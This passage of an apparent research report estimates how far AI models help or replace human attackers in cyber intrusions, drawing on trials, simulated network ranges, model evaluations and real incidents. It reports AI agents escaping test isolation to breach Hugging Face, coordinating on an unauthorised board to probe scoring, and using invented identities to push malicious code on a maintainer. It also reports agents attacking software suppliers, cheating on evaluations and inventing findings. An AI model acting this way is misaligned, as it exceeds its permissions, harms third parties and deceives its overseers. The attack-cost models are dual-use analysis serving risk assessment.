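Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it improved their performance throughout. Skilled hackers already have those basic skills, and the smaller gains for technical participants fit the idea that chatbots help less as skill rises. But the difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain than the gains themselves, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

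If the technical participants' speed-up were real and held for every hour of an operation, a team with enough skilled labour to run ten operations at once could run fourteen.

### Experts with and without a model

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled trial of experts. The study was about reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without seeing the code its programmers wrote. Hackers do this to find flaws in software whose makers keep the code private. The participants were 24 experts, with an average of six years of experience, and 24 novices, with an average of two.

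Each participant worked on two challenges of similar difficulty and was randomly assigned AI help on one of them. This design suits a field with few experts, because every expert provides results both with and without a model. Participants could choose among several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then explained in writing how an attacker could obtain a secret from the program, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the minutes spent.

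With AI, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, an increase of about 98 per cent before the rates were rounded. That left no significant difference between them and the experts. The experts' rate rose only slightly with AI, and not significantly.

Basque and colleagues' results suggest why the experts gained so little. The models were very good at recognising standard algorithms, such as common data encodings, and people could deal with those parts up to 2.4 times faster. On other parts of the programs, the models named 57 per cent of functions correctly and people 65 per cent, not a significant difference. Experts with AI produced 84 labels and comments on average, compared with 54 without it, but the ones the model wrote did not correlate with better understanding. False answers from the models also harmed some experts' work, particularly when the experts were looking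 for vulnerabilities.

A large speed-up on one part of a job can be hard to detect in the job as a whole. If recognising standard algorithms takes a fifth of an expert's time, making that part 2.4 times faster would make the whole job only about 13 per cent faster. A study with 24 experts would probably miss a gain of that size, because it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is large compared with the ordinary variation between people. The result is good evidence that 2024 models did not double experts' speed, but much weaker evidence against a modest gain.

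The experts still did most of the work. They averaged more than an hour on each challenge, chose which pieces of code to ask about, judged the answers and wrote up the solution. The setting was also narrower than real hacking, because participants could read the program but not run it, and nobody had to break into anything. The researchers recruited mainly through personal and professional contacts and let participants classify themselves as experts, although the experts did score higher than the novices without AI.

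Two other studies compare skilled people with AI agents, so they don't measure how much a professional gains by working with one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professionals with AI agents on a university's live network. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents working alone with the human results from Basque and colleagues' study.

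#### The contest results

The largest reported gains for experts come from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells training. In one three-day contest with 36 challenges in nine technical fields, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Across all skill levels, teams with AI achieved up to 1.4 times as much as those without it. Elite teams with AI achieved up to 4.1 times as much as elite teams without it, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

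Novices seemed to gain most in the two trials, whereas elite teams did in the contest. The tools may explain some of this difference. A chatbot answers questions, and beginners have more to ask. An agent carries out tasks, so its user needs the skill to choose sensible tasks and notice when the results are wrong.

But the contest did not assign AI to teams at random. Teams that arrived with a working set of agents had probably prepared more thoroughly and may have been better hackers already, in which case part of their advantage over teams without AI came from their own ability. An agent can also solve some challenges without help while the team works on others, so the 4.1 figure may combine expert assistance with autonomous hacking. It also does not measure how many hours of human work went into each solution.

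Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* covers another of the company's contests, in which 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts. These made up 2.7 per cent of all accounts and earned 4.6 per cent of the points, so they did better than the average account. The other accounts earned the rest of the points, but the people behind them may have used AI as well. The company also reports that its midpoint solving time fell from about 26 hours in 2024 to 14 hours in 2026, but it calls these figures directional because the number and mix of challenges changed over the period.

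### Security teams looking for real flaws

Projects in which researchers direct a model to search real software could give better evidence than contests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "particularly strong evidence" that AI gives meaningful help in finding software flaws. Its examples include Google's Big Sleep agent, which found a critical flaw, and a competition in which one system found most of the planted flaws by itself. These results show what a model can find, but not how much time it saves a skilled researcher, who may still have to choose the software, discard false alarms and work out which flaws matter.

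*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) covers Project Glasswing, which gave software companies access to a frontier model. The companies disclosed many more flaws once they had it. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier number. Disclosures of complex weaknesses, which no automatic test can confirm, rose about as much as disclosures of weaknesses a machine can check. This suggests people still did much of the checking, since someone had to judge whether each complex weakness was real.

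If the model helped the companies' own staff find more flaws, the additional disclosures should have come from those staff. But flaws the companies found themselves account for only about a third of the rise, or two fifths if they also found the flaws with no credited finder. Outside researchers reported most of the rest. The model may have helped the companies handle those reports, but that is different from helping skilled people find flaws faster.

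The study also does not count staff hours, so the increase cannot be converted into a speed-up per person. Public records of flaws are a poor substitute because a company may reserve a flaw's official identifier only when the repair is ready, which can make a long investigation look short. No published project appears to count the hours that skilled people spent directing a model and checking its output.

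### Limits of the trials

The models in RAND's trial are now well out of date. In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). A skilled hacker can now hand over tasks that technical participants with chatbots could not finish in eight hours. This could speed up experts by much more than the trial's 1.4-fold estimate, but nobody has measured the effect.

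Research on chemical and biological weapons shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) surveys earlier trials and reports that Anthropic found no significant uplift when it tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in 2024. A later trial reported a 2.53-fold improvement with Claude Opus 4. The two trials differed in design, so the newer model may not explain the whole gap.

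Refusals also reduced the help that participants received. Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial met at least one refusal, and a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people, had to follow up three or more times. A thief with the weights could remove the refusals through further training. Refusals were probably not the main reason for the poor results on the harder chains, though, because half of the AI group never met one and almost nobody completed those chains.

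RAND's challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. A model that suggests a fast but conspicuous method could therefore save time in the trial but ruin a real operation. A model could also help an expert choose a quieter method, a benefit the trial would not have measured. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, although such tests are much more expensive to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

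Neither randomised study tested the skilled state operators who matter most for decisions about weight security. RAND deliberately recruited people below expert level to learn how AI affects lower-skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that highly skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI tools, which fits the results of both trials. But state operators differ from Basque and colleagues' experts in more than skill, and may spend much of their time on tasks that neither study included, such as adapting tools to one target or keeping access after the first break-in.

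Researchers have estimated AI's effect on these attackers rather than measured it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses judgements from human and simulated experts to model attacks by groups at different levels of RAND's scale. It defines "efficacy uplift" as the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by its chance without AI, so a rise from 20 to 30 per cent is an uplift of 1.5. In these estimates, the best AI of the time improved the odds in every scenario except data theft by a capable professional (OC2) and espionage by one of the most capable states (OC5). More advanced AI improved them further in every scenario except the espionage one.

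This finding is less reassuring than it looks, because the maximum possible efficacy uplift is lower for stronger attackers. An attacker who already succeeds 80 per cent of the time cannot have an uplift above 1.25. The measure also ignores labour. If AI halved the operator-hours a state service needed for the same espionage, with the same chance of success, the service's efficacy uplift would be exactly 1, yet it could run twice as many operations with the same staff.

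## How much of an intrusion can current models carry out unattended?

There is much more evidence about autonomous hacking than about expert assistance. The strongest models of 2026 can take over a small simulated company network on their own if they are given initial access and nobody is defending the network. At least one can also find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working exploits for them. Outside test environments, AI agents did most of the work in an espionage campaign in 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. But nobody appears to have published a test in which a model completed a whole intrusion against a hardened target with active defenders.

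### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's trial, also builds cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

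In each run, a model works alone until it succeeds or has used 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns when it has completed the attack but gets no signal of partial progress. AISI reported the first complete runs in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and better ones in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The May results included a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

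| Model | Reported | Complete runs on The Last Ones | Complete runs on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first Mythos checkpoint completed 22. So a model that fails to finish may still get a long way into the network.

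Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with one from about 26 to 88 per cent. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. There is some further evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, since the first one got stuck on Cooling Tower's ordinary computer systems and never reached the end.

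Small improvements at each step also add up over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time to finish three runs in ten, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish six in ten.

Nobody helps the model during a run, but AISI gives it access to the network at the start. A complete run is therefore an unattended attack from that foothold onwards, which is slightly less than a fully autonomous intrusion. AISI's experts also put the flaws into the network, so it is certain to have a route to the end, which a real network may not have.

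#### Nobody is watching the network

The biggest difference from a real attack is that the ranges have no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies use. A model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

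Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the 32 steps carried a 5 per cent chance that a defender would notice and shut the attack down. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed would be about 19 per cent, so a 60 per cent success rate on the undefended range would fall to about 12 per cent. With a 2 per cent chance of detection at each step, it would fall to about 31 per cent. A model might be able to act more quietly if it had a reason to, but it has none on this range.

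Detection also makes it harder to try again. A model that succeeds three times in ten would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts if nobody noticed the failures. But alert staff might respond to the first failure by closing the route that the next attempt needed. This is a problem for a spy who wants to get into one particular organisation, but not for criminals who attack many weak networks.

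AISI's tests may also overstate ability because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating, meaning illegitimate routes to a good score, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AISI has not said that cheating explains any of the complete runs on its ranges.

#### The budget may be too small

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and that the strongest models were still improving at the limit of 100 million. A model may therefore fail a run because it ran out of tokens.

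McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at large budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could achieve, while results at small budgets indicate what is available to everyone else. A state that had stolen a model could afford far more computing than AISI uses in a run, so AISI's figures are closer to a lower limit on what that state could achieve on an undefended network.

Models that anyone can download are further behind. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest such model it had tested by July 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier. AISI and its American counterpart later judged that another open model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models. By late November 2026 AISI had announced no newer range result for a closed model.

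### The length of tasks that models can finish

AISI also tracks how long a task models can finish by themselves, using self-contained challenges such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does. It measures a challenge's length by the time a cyber expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 80 per cent. AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent time horizon at 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

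In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. Its later estimates show much faster doubling, at rates that depend on the budget and the models included. The table also gives a separate estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested ten professional security experts for comparison and measured horizons at a 50 per cent success rate. The Lyptus estimate comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and the doubling times for AISI's July analysis come from its *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

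| Estimate | Models covered | Tokens per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Since 2024 | 2 million | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Past year | 2.5 million | 67 to 91 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Past year | 50 million | 40 to 50 days |

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at eight months. With a doubling time of 50 days, it would grow more than 150-fold. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, and a short period that includes two unusually strong models is a poor basis for a forecast. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The 4.7-month estimate is more robust, because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model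 was left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from the software tasks of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models.

AISI's tests are nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. In May the collection had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens in July, the estimated time horizon of the strongest models rose from about two hours to about 14. Unless AISI had added longer tasks since May, the 14-hour estimate is longer than any task it tested.

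AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. The 30 million tokens needed for the 20-hour range fit this pattern. If the pattern continued, an unattended campaign equivalent to several weeks of expert work would need billions of tokens, many times the number allotted to a range run.

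The horizon measures unattended work on one stage of an intrusion against undefended targets. A model with a 14-hour horizon may be able to find and exploit a difficult flaw by itself, but the tasks don't require it to decide which machine to attack next or remember what it learned on the previous one. AISI's ranges are better evidence about those abilities, though there are too few to calculate a trend.

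### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's evidence that Astra is Critical mostly concerns finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can write an attack on a known flaw. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in its training data, OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra was much more successful than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting its own code to run, and it used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

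OpenAI's experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined new flaws into an attack that escaped the browser's protective isolation and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it found several new flaws and used them to give an ordinary account full control of the machine. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks in Testing*, by the security company Socket, relays OpenAI's account that this second attack took less than 12 hours.

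These attacks cover two stages of an intrusion, gaining a foothold and obtaining administrator rights. The targets were hardened software, more difficult to attack than anything in AISI's ranges, but no security team was watching. Astra found the flaws on its own, but OpenAI has not published a test in which it went on to cross a defended network and reach a final objective.

It is also unclear how much the experts did. "Expert-led" could mean that they only chose the target and checked the result, or that they steered Astra away from unpromising ideas. OpenAI has withheld the product names and attack details while the flaws may remain unrepaired, which is responsible but means that outsiders can't yet check its most important results.

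#### Outside tests

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The first, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware without planted flaws or a planned route to success. The second, CyScenarioBench, tests operations with several stages, in which the model must plan and recover from mistakes. The third consists of 22 shorter tasks in three fields.

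| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The CyScenarioBench result is the best published evidence that Astra can carry an operation through several stages. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, though, the average depends heavily on which ones Irregular chose.

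Astra made almost no progress on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. There are few short tasks, so the true change could be larger or smaller, but the result fits Google's observation that the automated attacks it had seen were fast and easy to notice. If models keep getting better at breaking in but not at hiding, defenders who monitor their networks will keep an advantage that AISI's ranges cannot measure.

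Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with OpenAI's results on the browser and the operating system. The two companies used different targets, and Astra broke into a common browser in Irregular's tests only after the testers had switched off part of the browser's isolation. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past it. OpenAI says its own test included an escape from that isolation. The results may also differ because experts led OpenAI's tests, or because of how much time and computing Astra had. Until someone outside OpenAI repeats the stronger result, it is reasonable to believe that Astra can sometimes defeat hardened software without believing that it can do so reliably.

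Testers usually loosen a model's safeguards before they measure its hacking ability. OpenAI's ExploitBench results for Astra are for the version available through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions, rather than the public version. Such results overstate what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, but are a better guide to what a thief with the weights could do.

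### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, detected that September, in which attackers used its Claude model against about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state probably sponsored the attackers. It estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by themselves. People chose the targets and intervened at a few important points in each operation, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it.

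This was a supervised agent, because the attackers still needed people for every operation. The targets were real organisations with their own defences. Anthropic said that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. This suggests that ordinary defences still stopped most attempts, though the attackers may have abandoned some targets for other reasons.

Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to convert into skilled labour saved. If it refers to hours of work, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. But a model can send thousands of commands while a person considers one decision. If the estimate mostly reflects the number of actions, the attackers may have saved much less than 80 to 90 per cent of their own time, particularly if they also had to build the system that directed the agents.

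Other security specialists doubted parts of the account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces, such as network addresses, that companies normally share so that others can look for the same attackers. Nobody outside the company could confirm its estimate of the model's share of the work. Some critics questioned how much the AI had added, because the attackers relied largely on public hacking tools.

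Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. The range tests partly hide this weakness. On The Last Ones, the test confirms when the model has succeeded. In a real attack with nobody checking, the attacker has to rely on the model's own judgement, and an agent that wrongly concludes it has finished will stop too early.

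The campaign also shows why the length of task a model can finish does not determine how much of an intrusion it can do. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the month it detected the campaign, and AISI later put that model's horizon at only 16 minutes with the smaller budget. Even a model of roughly that ability could do most of an operation if people split the work into short tasks and connected the results. A longer horizon mainly reduces how much splitting, checking and connecting people must do.

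### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest real case of an unattended intrusion against a working company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that asks models to develop attacks on flawed software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world, but they reached Hugging Face and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, but Astra did not.

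Nobody at OpenAI chose the target or supervised the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the company found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR investigated the incident independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents had set themselves an objective their task did not require, and divided the work among themselves without a person coordinating them.

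The breach is stronger evidence than a range result because Hugging Face had not prepared its systems as a puzzle with a guaranteed solution, and it had staff who could respond. They also used AI in their response, but had to use an open Chinese model because Anthropic's models refused to help. However, the breach does not establish that the systems were hardened, and a company that hosts other people's models and data has to accept a lot of material from outsiders.

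The number of agents also makes the breach hard to compare with AISI's results. A run on The Last Ones uses one model with a fixed budget, whereas hundreds of agents shared what they learned in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack may show what a well-funded attacker could do by running many copies at once, rather than what one agent could do alone.

OpenAI has since argued that its normal safeguards would have prevented the breach. It also built a test around the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests, and OpenAI reported that Astra never did. AISI got a different result in September, when it tested whether models would attack the suppliers of software they had not been asked to touch. According to The Next Web, Astra completed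 such an attack in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The two tests gave models different opportunities to exceed their instructions, so neither gives a general rate at which Astra does so. AISI's result does show that Astra can complete such an attack in a simulation without anyone directing it.

### Attacks that people stopped

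AISI had an incident of its own in late July 2026, while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in all, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

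In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm.

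These unattended attacks on real targets failed, partly because the route the agent chose required a person's approval, and persuading a suspicious expert is a different skill from breaking into a machine. Mistakes in AISI's task description led some agents to believe there was no legitimate solution, which may have pushed them towards unusual methods. However, agents behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions.

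According to OpenAI, its models also got onto the public internet during separate tests that Irregular ran, which were meant to be isolated. In these incidents, as at Hugging Face, the agents were working on difficult tasks with many of the usual restrictions removed, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a model sold to the public would do the same. They are better evidence of ability, since nobody helped the agents and the people they approached did not know a test was under way.

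AISI thought the agents had nearly succeeded in several of the cases. Careful people stopped them, and AISI had no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable model.

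## Which capability lowers an attacker's costs more?

Autonomous hacking can cut an attacker's costs much further than expert assistance, but only when failed attempts cost little. With expert assistance, people still do part of the work, so an intrusion costs at least their pay. In published tests, an unattended attempt has cost about one dollar to a few hundred dollars. But if defenders catch an attempt, the attacker may lose tools or access worth far more than the computing. A skilled hacker with AI help can then be cheaper, because he fails less often. Nobody appears to have measured how often capable defenders would catch the strongest models.

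### Costs paid once and costs paid for every target

An attacker can build a tool once and use it many times. If he spends F on tools and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and v on each of N targets, his average cost per target is F/N + v. A $200,000 tool adds $2,000 to that average if he uses it on 100 targets, and $20 if he uses it on 10,000. The amount v covers operator-hours, the servers and accounts he attacks from, and whatever he loses when a defender detects him.

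| Cost | Effect of expert assistance | Effect of an autonomous model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and exploits (fixed) | Specialists build them faster | Computing replaces most of the specialists' time |
| Operator-hours (per target) | Fall for the tasks the model helps with | Fall to nearly zero |
| Servers and accounts (per target) | Little change | Little change, plus the cost of running the model |
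| Loss on detection (per target) | May fall if the model helps an expert work more quietly | May rise if the model fails often or attacks conspicuously |

In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda relays a simple model of fixed costs by Carlini and colleagues. The value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. An exploit that cost $200,000 and earns $1,000 per victim needs 200 victims to break even, while one that cost $2,000 needs two. Cheap exploits therefore make it worthwhile to attack software that few people use. The profit per victim has to be net of v, though, so an attacker with cheap exploits and expensive operators must still choose victims carefully.

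Searching for flaws suits an unattended model particularly well, because the attacker can test the software on his own machines, where no defender is watching, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring the cost of a success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On one challenge, which involved a badly used encryption scheme, a model succeeded in only 1.7 per cent of attempts. Each attempt cost $3.81, so each success cost $224. The successful runs averaged only $2.87, since a model stops when it reaches its goal, so counting only those runs would greatly understate the cost of the attack.

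Better models lower this cost further. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though the two models have the same price per token, and that Astra discovered zero-days the older model had missed. None of these figures include the work of confirming that each flaw is real and useful, which someone may still have to do.

### Where the money goes in large attacks

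In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) study which parts of an attack cost the most. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in hacking is a "cost collapse" in stages that used to need scarce experts or a lot of time. They propose tracking the price of a basket of representative attacks, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods.

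To find the expensive stages, the researchers chose thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated how many days a median-skilled Google specialist would need to repeat each stage without AI. The researchers converted the days into costs using a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of an attack's total resources.

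| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (building malware and exploits) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control (communicating with hacked machines) | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

Weaponisation cost $206,700 on average, or roughly 100 working days at that salary. Much of this cost is fixed, because an attacker can often reuse malware and exploits, whereas reconnaissance is mostly a cost per target. There are exceptions to both. Stuxnet's creators built it for one kind of target, and WannaCry spread to many victims without separate reconnaissance for each.

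The averages are also fragile. Actions on objectives cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, the 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software supplier. Only one or two experts made the initial estimate of each attack's cost, and they worked from detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, which is easier than devising the attack. All thirteen attacks had succeeded or come close to causing great harm, so the estimates don't cover the cost of failed attempts, which matters a great deal for an unattended model.

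Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. That result is long out of date, but the cost shares do not depend on it, because the experts assumed no help from AI.

### How far help for experts can cut costs

The arithmetic that applied to Google's tenfold threshold also applies to the labour in a single intrusion. If a model makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the labour cost falls to (1 − f) + f/s of what it was. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 operator-hours at $100 an hour, or $10,000. A model that makes 60 per cent of the work three times as fast cuts those 60 hours to 20. The other 40 hours don't change, so the intrusion now costs $6,000.

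Making the model much faster would save the attacker little more. Even if it did its 60 per cent of the work instantly and for free, the intrusion would still cost $4,000. Helping with more of the work matters more than speed. A model that tripled the speed of 90 per cent of the work would bring the cost down to the same $4,000.

Cutting an attacker's hours tenfold requires f, the share of the work the model assists with, to be at least 0.9, even if the model is infinitely fast. At f = 0.99, the model would have to work eleven times as fast as a person. On a 100-hour job, the attacker would then do one hour of work unaided and spend about nine hours on work that used to take 99. That is hard to distinguish from supervising an agent, so expert assistance on this scale is nearly autonomy.

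The cost shares in Google DeepMind's study lead to the same conclusion. Weaponisation and reconnaissance make up about 55 per cent of the average attack's cost, so tripling the speed of both would leave 63 per cent of the cost, close to the hypothetical case. Making both free would leave 45 per cent. To cut the cost tenfold, a model would have to make the five most expensive stages free, leaving people to do only installation and command and control.

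Measured speed-ups are much smaller. In RAND's trial, technical participants worked an estimated 1.4 times as fast with chatbots, although the result was not statistically significant. If that speed-up applied to all 100 hours, the intrusion would still cost about $7,100.

#### Bottlenecks

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that a model can change the economics of hacking without automating every step. It starts from "attacker scarcity", the shortage of experts that limits how many organisations face serious attacks at once. A company with 50 employees may be safe from expert hackers only because they have more valuable targets. If a model consistently speeds up the steps that hold experts back, they can attack such companies too, even though a person still directs each operation.

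The formula above can understate this effect because it counts the total hours of work and ignores who does them. For example, a group might have ten operators and one exploit developer, each working 40 hours a week, with each operation taking 40 hours of the operators' time and 20 of the developer's. The operators have time for ten operations a week, but the developer has time for only two. If a model makes the developer five times as fast, the group can run ten operations a week, even though the labour in each has fallen by only 27 per cent, from 60 hours to 44.

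Assistance can therefore help an attacker much more than its effect on average cost suggests, if it reaches the scarcest specialist. The gain stops at the next bottleneck. In this example, the operators are now fully occupied, so speeding up the developer further would achieve nothing. Irregular's business is testing models, which gives it an interest in partial abilities being seen as important, but the argument is sound for groups short of one particular skill. It is weaker for groups whose members can all do each other's jobs.

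### What an unattended success costs

For an unattended model, the attacker pays for every attempt, including the failures. Let c be the cost of an attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and d the loss when it fails. On average he needs 1/p attempts for one success, of which (1 − p)/p fail. The cost per success is therefore

(c + (1 − p)d) / p.

With d = 0, this is Irregular's measure. Suppose an unattended model's attempt costs $100 and succeeds three times in ten. If failures cost nothing, each success costs about $333, a thirtieth of an unaided hacker's $10,000 and about an eighteenth of an AI-assisted hacker's $6,000. If each failure costs about $2,430, the model costs as much per success as the assisted hacker. At $10,000 per failure, it costs about $23,700 per success, far more than either hacker.

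The break-even loss depends more on the model's success rate than on the price of computing. If attempts were free, it would rise only from $2,430 to about $2,570. If the model succeeded six times in ten instead of three, it would rise to $8,750, and at nine in ten it would reach $53,000. At one in ten, it would fall to about $560, and the assisted hacker would be cheaper whenever a failure cost more than that.

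This comparison favors the human hacker because it assumes that, with assistance, he always succeeds. If he succeeded nine times in ten and lost the same amount when he failed, the break-even loss would rise to $2,850. If he succeeded no more often than the model, the model would be cheaper whatever a failure cost. The human's advantage therefore depends on his higher success rate, and the gap between the two rates is shrinking on existing tests.

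#### What the attacker loses when he fails

For a criminal trying thousands of poorly defended websites, d may be close to zero. In the September 2026 campaign against more than 1,200 websites, the hacker paid about $4 per site, or $50 per breach, and more than nine in ten attempts failed. If each failure had cost him even $100, a breach would have cost about $1,150.

A spy targeting one particular organisation may not get a second try, and Irregular adds that a failure may also bring him legal or political trouble. In such cases, Irregular gives more weight to the chance of success within a few attempts than to the cost per success. If a model succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts and the spy has only one, spending more on computing improves his chance only if it raises that rate.

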